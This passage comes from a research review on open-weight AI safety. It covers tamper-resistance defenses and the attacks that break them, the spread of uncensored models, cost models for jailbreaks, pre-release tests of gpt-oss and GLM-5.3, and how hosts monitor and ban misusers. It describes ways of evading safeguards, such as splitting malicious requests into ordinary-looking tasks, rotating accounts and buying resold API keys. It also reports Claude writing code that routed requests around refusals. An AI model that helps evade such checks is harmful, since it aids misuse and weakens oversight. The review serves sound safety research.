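Developers have to build any defense against tampering into the model before they release it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. A well-known one, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. SEAM ties harmful and ordinary abilities together, so that training the model to do harm makes it worse at everything. CRL pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless content.

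Only TAR and CRL, of the five defended Llama models in the study, showed any improvement. The table compares them with the undefended model.

| Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights | Worst harm score after tampering | Ability score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

CRL did help against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR helped most against deliberate attacks, but it made the model much less capable. Part of the drop on the capability test came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave the TAR model only 24 percent, compared with roughly 10 percent for random guessing. An attacker would do better with an undefended model of the same size.

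TAR's measured benefit also depends on the grading system. Under a second system, the model with TAR scored an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that difference may be only because the model with TAR is less able and so writes less convincing answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models with ordinary safety training. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' ability to below guessing, but their harm scores after an attack were still 0.70 or more. The settings may not have suited these models, at least for CTRL.

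Defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and only 2 percent harmful data. After the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the two defenses they tuned brought the score below 0.82. A defense like this could be useful where someone else limits the training, as on a host's fine-tuning service, but a person with the weights can train for as long as they like.

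Most of these defenses also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* objects that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two simple, well-known attacks that require no training. The attacks raised success rates from generally below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model, the defense and the set of harmful requests.

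TAR again held up best. On one set of requests to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time against TAR, 73 percent against SEAM and 85 percent against the model with neither defense. Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, which raises the success rates. But ten well-chosen variations achieved on average 85 percent of the success rate of all 96, so an attacker doesn't need to try many.

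They also found that both defenses made the model less capable. On MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, the undefended model scored 68 percent, compared with 63 percent with SEAM and 47 percent with TAR. Their own proposed defense, ART, simulates one of the two cheap attacks during training. On a small Gemma model, ART cut that attack's success rate from 93 to 49 percent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 percent.

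Published claims for such defenses have often been too optimistic. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, inventors frequently report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defense, the most durable ones lasted several hundred steps.

### Removing knowledge as well as refusals

The defenses above mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep people from reaching it. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data looked more promising, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added later. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this evidence in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

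They conclude that knowing how much information a released model contains is not enough to guarantee that an attacker will need many training updates to restore an ability, because the same model can be written with different weights. Suppose that a model's answers depend only on the product of two weights. The pairs 1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1 give identical answers and contain the same information. But if training raises the second weight by 0.1, the product rises by 0.1 in the first version and by 1 in the second, so the second version learns faster.

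A guarantee based only on information has to cover both versions, so the faster one limits it:

guaranteed number of updates ≤ updates needed by the fastest equivalent version

Rosati and colleagues also construct an artificial model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in a single update. So even removing all information about a task from a model can't guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it.

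Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on two real models with 6.9 billion weights from an earlier project, Deep Ignorance. That project's developers had filtered dangerous biology out of one model's training data but not the other's. Rosati and colleagues trained both models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates. They also rewrote the weights in ways that left each model's answers unchanged but altered how quickly it learned.

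| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model removed its entire advantage. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

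On new questions (last column), the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, down from almost 15. Each average comes from only three runs, so the 6-point gap may be due to chance. The researchers also sped up only the filtered model in this comparison, and an attacker could presumably speed up the unfiltered one too.

The mathematical result is more certain than the experimental one, but narrower. It rules out a guarantee based on information alone, so a developer that filters its training data still has to attack the finished model to measure its resistance. Filtering may also help because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to obtain it first.

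### Larger models have more to expose

Tampering is about equally effective on small and large models, but it doesn't give an attacker the same thing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how dangerous a model is before and after someone removes its safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two shares:

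effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a test of relevant knowledge × share of dangerous requests it complies with

They applied this to Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. The smallest answered about 55 percent of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85 percent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent.

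If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95 percent of harmful requests after tampering, their effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95) and 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). With safeguards in place, most of the models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer that tested only the safeguarded models would conclude that its larger models were no more dangerous than its smaller ones.

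The growth with size is steeper after accounting for guessing. The questions have four possible answers, so a model answering at random would get 25 percent right on average. Of the 75 percentage points above that floor, the smallest model earned 30 (40 percent) and the largest 60 (80 percent).

When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. A second removal technique caused almost no loss in models of any size.

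The gap widened in the same way for Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The measure is only a proxy, because the knowledge questions are harmless and a model may be worse at real weapons work than at a multiple-choice test. It is better for comparing models than for estimating how much harm one could do.

### Altered copies spread

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download a copy from someone who has already removed them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, Transformer, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

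A broader search in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories, which are the pages where users publish models and data. They fall into four groups:

| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Original altered models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Blends of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1% |

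Compressed copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one, and they need less memory, so they run on cheaper machines. If Hugging Face or the maker deletes an original, its copies stay up until someone removes them too. The same search found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include an altered model, recommend one or use one by default, so some people may be using these models without having sought them out.

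*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives the best estimate of how often people download these models. By September 2025, 8,608 repositories had a combined 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than one popular unaltered Qwen model. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers.

The three counts can't show growth because each used different search terms. The 2025 search, for example, included words such as "roleplay" and probably caught some models made for fiction. Download totals don't show how many people downloaded a model, since one person may download it several times, or what they used it for.

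In a test with 50 unsafe requests, 20 of the altered models complied with 80.0 percent on average, while five unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent. As in the other studies, model size made little difference to compliance.

Five accounts were responsible for 60.6 percent of the downloads, so a platform could make altered models much harder to find by acting against a few publishers. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

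### What each side costs the attacker

The table compares the two routes. The prices for hosted models come from FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through | From $58 to more than $14,000 across all subjects tested | Under $200 for a model with 70 billion weights in 2024, or nothing if someone has shared an altered copy |
| Each later use | The normal API price | Electricity or rented computing |
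| Skill | Little for the weakest models, expert for the strongest | Some for tampering, little for running a shared copy |
| Hardware | Any computer with an internet connection | A home computer for small models, several high-end GPUs for the largest |
| Risk of being noticed | The host can log failed attempts and close the account | The developer sees nothing, though a company that rents out the hardware might |
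| Effect of a patch | May force a new search | None on copies already in use |

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which a team removed most of one model's safeguards for $200. That is the only such price here, and tampering has probably become cheaper since. Another team altered a version of Llama 2 in about an hour on a home graphics card.

Two formulas bring the main costs together:

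hosted model: C = F(1 + p) + nu

released weights: C = F + nu

C is the attacker's total cost, F is the cost of finding one way past the safeguards, p is the number of patches that force a new search, n is the number of uses, and u is the cost of each use. F and u can differ between the two formulas. The second formula has no p because a patch doesn't affect a copy that the attacker already has.

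Suppose an attacker uses the model 1,000 times at $0.05 per use, or $50 in all. A request to Claude Opus 5.5 with 2,000 tokens each way costs about $0.05, and for simplicity the example uses the same price for released weights. The number of uses and the ten patches are invented.

| Case | F | p | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest hosted model on the leaderboard, never patched | $58 | 0 | $108 |
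| The same model, patched ten times | $58 | 10 | $688 |
| Best-defended hosted models, never patched | At least $14,000 | 0 | At least $14,050 |
| The same models, patched ten times | At least $14,000 | 10 | At least $154,050 |
| Released weights, attacker removes the safeguards | $200 | – | $250 |
| Released weights, attacker downloads an altered copy | $0 | – | $50 |

A hosted model with weak safeguards that are never patched is cheaper to attack than released weights whose safeguards the attacker has to remove. After three patches it would be more expensive, because the attacker would have to break the safeguards four times at $58 each, for a total of $232. Attacking the hosted model always costs more than using a shared copy of released weights whose safeguards have already been removed, but the hosted model may be more capable, which could be worth the extra money.

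By these formulas, an attacker targeting one of the best-defended models pays at least $13,800 more if the model is hosted than if its weights are released, even before the host has patched anything. Ten patches add another $140,000, assuming each one forces the attacker to start over. If a small change to the old technique gets past each patch for a tenth of the original cost, ten patches add only $14,000, about as much as hosting adds before any patches.

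Sharing lowers the cost per person of both altered models and jailbreaks. If 1,000 people use a copy that someone paid $200 to alter, the alteration costs $0.20 per person and never has to be repeated. A jailbreak that 1,000 people share is just as cheap, but it stops working for all of them once the host patches it. Paid services have also made the initial alteration inexpensive. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one that would cost $60 for three months of access.

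The formulas leave out the attacker's time and skill, and the risk of losing an account or attracting police attention. They treat every patch as equally disruptive and every model as equally useful. They also assume that the attacker's search eventually succeeds, but FAR.AI's search failed on the two best-defended models.

Hardware is the largest omission for released weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB, but eight H100 GPUs, which are expensive data-center processors, have 640 GB of memory in total. Dombrowski and colleagues had a machine with eight H100s and couldn't remove the model's safeguards on it with their toolkit, but they succeeded with separate code and a version compressed to 8 bits per weight. At an invented rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, 100 hours on such a machine would cost $2,400, twelve times the $200 in the table. Compressed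 to 4 bits per weight, the model would take up about 203 GB and fit on three of these GPUs, but it would lose some quality.

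## gpt-oss and GLM-5.2: testing before weights are released

A developer that publishes weights can act on a danger only if it finds the danger before release. Tampering defeated the safeguards of all 21 models in TamperBench, so the developer has to judge its model as if the safeguards were gone. Counting how often the released version refuses harmful requests doesn't show what the model could do without safeguards.

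The developer also has to allow for attackers who improve. They can keep a copy for years, and better training data, software tools and hardware may get more out of the same weights:

ability to plan for = ability without safeguards + what attackers can add later

A host can retest its model and respond whenever a new technique appears. The developer of an open-weight model has to leave a safety margin for techniques that don't exist yet, and can only guess how large it should be. The margin matters most while the model is among the best available for download.

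### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

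The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its score on general science questions stayed the same.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions. Some questions involved laboratory instructions into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

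The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to simulate a jailbroken model. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

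| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the other three; generally level with or ahead of the other open-weight models |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, and no clear improvement on the original gpt-oss |
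| Five simulated computer networks | No success without hints, for gpt-oss or o3 |

Refusals are a poor guide to a model's capability. In one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. But even the fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. To see whether this made the model less capable in biology, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no substantial effect.

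Fine-tuning helped little with hacking because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection when making them on a live system.

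"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

### How far the test can be trusted

The study probably underestimates what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets, gave the model only basic software tools, and didn't try to restore the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out.

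But gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models was probably smaller than the study found, because the team did not fine-tune those models in the same way. If fine-tuning raised R1's biology scores by 5 points, gpt-oss's lead in SecureBio's tests would disappear. The finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how dangerous anyone could make it.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, using its own framework and deciding without external oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests and the evaluator METR gave feedback, but OpenAI chose the threshold and made the decision. Transformer adds that people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. This doesn't undermine the study, which assumed that people would remove them.

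A more serious problem is that open-weight models keep improving. In August 2025, OpenAI could reassure people by showing that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3. By June 2026, the best open-weight model was well beyond o3's level. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, found that GLM-5.2 from Z.ai was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025. In hacking, it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

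The results for gpt-oss still hold, but they are weak evidence about the open-weight models that attackers would choose now. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### GLM-5.2, hosted and downloaded

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on June 13, 2026, and published the weights three days later under a license that lets anyone modify them. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that the model has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 TB. Uncompressed, it would need 19 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 377 GB, which fits on a single machine with eight of those GPUs.

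The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, so the hacking comparison between the two models is presumably incomplete.

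Other tests had less extreme results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than US models did. It also seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The security firm Irregular gave the model a set of long, multi-step attacks, and it completed none. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often managed the early steps but failed to build on them.

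Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing its weights, and gpt-oss received extensive training of this kind. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals makes a large difference to casual users, who can misuse the model without altering it or looking for an altered copy. It helps skilled attackers less, because they can remove refusals with little effort. SaferAI's capability scores are a stronger reason to worry about skilled attackers than its refusal results.

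Z.ai both hosts GLM-5.2 and releases its weights, so it can add a classifier to its own service but not to downloaded copies or other companies' services. A patch to the hosted version is therefore much less useful than it would be if the weights were private. It still protects people who come across harmful content by accident, and it stops misusers who won't bother to switch to another copy or service. More determined misusers can switch, without having to find a new jailbreak.

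### When equal models are already available

Developers often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A large part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that another open model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable one, while withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits. The argument is sound for a model clearly behind the best open-weight ones, but the result depends on which models it is compared with.

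A hosted model is a doubtful baseline for an open-weight model. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, which assumed that attackers could jailbreak o3 completely. Even if they could at the time, OpenAI could later patch or withdraw o3, whereas an open-weight model of equal ability would remain available without safeguards. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw those either.

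The baseline also rises with every release. In an invented example, the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, experts consider anything above 70 unacceptable, and developers may release a model that scores at most 3 points above the best one available. The first release scores 53, the second 56, and the seventh 71. The rule allows all seven, even though the last scores above 70. Adding an absolute limit of 70 would have prevented the seventh release. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

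A developer might answer that holding back would achieve nothing, because a competitor would release a similar model anyway. Some evidence supports this. Transformer reports that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to release openly, another can publish it after minimal evaluation. It proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. But if each developer assumes that the others will release their models, all of them will, even if they would all prefer a common limit.

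Holding a model back can also give defenders time. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities.

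*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's two tests. The first required working exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The second required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of tasks, Mythos Preview on 6 percent, and GLM-5.2 on none.

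Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking.

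The marginal-risk defense therefore applies poorly to GLM-5.3, because no earlier open-weight model could do what it did in these tests. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use it too, so the net effect depends on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

### The November 2026 framework

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but in November 2026 it and the safety organization Concordia AI issued one for open-weight models generally, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Many existing safety procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The framework replaces these with measures that take effect before the weights are released or that other organizations can carry out afterwards.

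Before training, a developer should estimate how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. Before release, the developer should simulate tampering and measure the most harmful abilities a well-resourced attacker could extract. Auditors should have full access to the weights for these tests. The developer should also compare the model with existing ones, and repeat the affected tests after any material change to its training, design or tools.

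Tse and colleagues set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, partly because a release reaches every kind of user at once. A professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with good defenses against hacking and unacceptable elsewhere. But released weights don't stay in one country, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared places they might reach.

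The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restrict access or release in stages, for example through an API or to vetted researchers |
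| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or hacking risks | Suspend or postpone the release |

The green zone condition is demanding, and it makes the reasoning behind worst-case tests a requirement for full release. If a developer finds out after releasing a model that it belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only a response by the wider ecosystem, such as the platforms that distribute copies.

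They also want developers to periodically review whether a series of releases has added up to an unacceptable risk. This addresses the moving baseline, but each developer would be reviewing risks that come partly from its competitors' models.

The threshold's main weakness is that it rests on an overall judgment of several factors instead of a fixed score. Two developers could choose different zones based on the same results, and one that wants to publish has a reason to choose green. Developers would have less room to do this if they committed to specific test scores before training, though a model can be dangerous in ways the chosen tests miss.

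### What a staged release can teach

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but, because of the model's hacking ability, delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened broader access through an API, and finally released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting ones, which require organizations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

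Until the developer releases the weights, it has all the advantages of hosting the model. It can see how people use the model, learn of jailbreaks and abilities that its own tests missed, and cancel the release. Defenders can also use the time to fix software that the model might help attack.

A short stage will miss flaws that take long to find. If testers have the same small chance of finding a particular flaw each day, then

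chance of finding it in time = 1 − e^(−length of stage ÷ average time to find it)

where e is about 2.718. The table assumes a flaw that testers would take 60 days to find on average, which is an invented figure.

| Length of the hosted stage | Chance of finding the flaw before the weights are out |
|---|---|
| 3 days, as with GLM-5.2 | 5% |
| 14 days, as planned for GLM-5.3 | 21% |
| 60 days | 63% |
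| 180 days | 95% |

More testers would shorten the search, but even a large group can need several days. In Anthropic's public demo of its classifiers in February 2025, nobody got past all eight questions until the sixth day, so a three-day trial with the same participants would have ended without a complete success.

If testing finds a danger, adding filters and refusals won't stop a determined attacker who has the weights. Protection that doesn't depend on refusals requires withholding the weights or removing the dangerous ability. The most useful result of a testing stage is therefore a reason to cancel the release, but a developer that has already announced a release date two weeks away will be reluctant to look for one.

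GLM-5.3 was released without strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is six times the 2024 price for a much less capable model, but still a small sum for a criminal group.

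How customers use a model through an API also doesn't show what people will do once they can change its weights. To learn that before releasing the weights, the developer has to let some testers fine-tune the model or do it in-house, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues propose giving auditors full access, and those auditors could try fine-tuning while the developer can still cancel the release. They would be using the methods known at the time, so the developer would still need a safety margin for what attackers learn later.

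## Account bans, usage monitoring and screened fine-tuning

A host knows which account sent each request, so it can review a user's activity over days or weeks as well as individual answers. It can also ban one user without changing the model for anyone else. How much this helps depends on how soon the host notices misuse and how easily a banned user can return.

### What one request doesn't show

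Some misuse looks harmless when a host sees only a piece of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, an Iranian user built malware and fake login pages with free Claude accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks. In another, a Chinese company advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play most of the matches. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and in two weeks of April 2026 the invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people.

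Hosts have several ways to act on a user's behavior as a whole:

| Control | What the host does | How users get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Asks suspicious users to prove who they are, and bans those who don't | A false identity, or access through someone else's account |
| Accumulated flags | Adds up an account's warning signs until they justify a closer look | Spreading the work over many accounts |
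| Later review | Searches stored conversations with classifiers and sometimes human reviewers | A service that stores nothing |
| Ban | Closes the account and others linked to it | A new account |
| Shared warnings | Tells other companies and governments what it found | A downloaded model, which has no host |

By counting the flags on each account, a host can act on weak evidence while investigating few ordinary users. Suppose a classifier mistakenly flags 1 in 1,000 of an ordinary user's requests and correctly flags 1 in 20 of an attacker's, and each sends 200 requests. Investigating after the first flag would mean investigating 18 percent of ordinary users. If the host waits for the fifth flag, it investigates about two ordinary users in a million and still catches the attacker 97 percent of the time. This approach suits attacks that need many attempts, such as the UK AI Security Institute's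 automated attack, which set off many flags. Real false flags are less evenly spread across users, because a security researcher may trigger a classifier every day, so someone still has to review an account before closing it.

Attackers can also divide their requests among several accounts. One person in Bangladesh mass-produced false political news by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. If the attacker in the example spread 200 requests evenly over 29 accounts, the chance that any one account would collect five flags would be about 0.02 percent. The host therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, for example by checking whether they use the same servers.

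Even a complete count of the hacking techniques a user tried can be a poor guide to the risk that user poses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 based on intent and skill, the help the model could give and the possible damage. A Chinese state-sponsored espionage group scored 100 after using 30 techniques, although several low-risk users had used more. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out one step of an attack after another with little human direction. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such sequences.

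Companies also see different parts of the same operation. Anthropic found an account writing political posts in Kenya in batches of 50 after OpenAI sent it a tip about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that the company began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp.

### A virology platform that came back within days

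In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

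The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and hid the content by using a service that kept no data. It also sent a competitor's model sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies.

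The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists kept using Claude through partner services that stored nothing. The platform's new version sent biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the routing code because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

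Anthropic reports no harm from the research and doesn't claim that the scientists intended any. But the classifier didn't stop everything. The project continued, and Claude later helped edit its research reports.

Most of the protection in this case still came from the classifier. It blocked the exchanges about the grant application before anyone investigated, and would have done so even if the company never banned users. The ban interrupted the platform for only a few days. The investigation probably had more lasting value, because governments learned of the research and Anthropic knew what to look for when the operator returned.

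Classifiers were also the main safeguard in a second case from the same month. A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning.

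In hacking cases, more of the harm tends to come before the ban. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using Claude only through access stolen from other customers. By the time Anthropic stopped the campaign, the activist had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied between 12 and 26 GB of data, including details of political donors.

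A quick response doesn't always prevent harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the operation by the Chinese group with the maximum risk score. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, and investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

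### Three months of misuse on a crime forum

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. On June 21, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that searches websites for weaknesses. It combined 14 conventional scanning tools with Claude Opus 4.8, which assessed the most serious weaknesses, and the open-weight model GLM-5, which wrote reports. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access and looked for partners to make money from it.

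Maor dates the first post to March 13, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives March 31, so the two posts were either 100 or 82 days apart. Neither article mentions a response from Anthropic. The posts are good evidence that Trim could still get access to Claude after publishing a guide to misusing it, but not that any one account survived that long. The evidence comes largely from Trim's own advertising, which is a poor guide to how well the jailbreaks or the product worked.

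Trim may not have needed a lasting account. The March post directed readers to a reseller who sold Claude API keys for $4. An API key works like a password for software, and whoever has it can send requests that the host charges to the key's owner. For a user who buys new access after every ban,

cost of bans = (length of project ÷ days until each ban) × price of new access

If the host banned Trim every 3 days, a 100-day project would cost about $133 in new keys. The table varies the two things a host can influence. The price of $4 per key is real, but the other figures are hypothetical.

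| Days until each ban | Price of new access | Cost over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4 | $133 |
| 1 | $4 | $400 |
| 3 | $100 | $3,333 |
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 |

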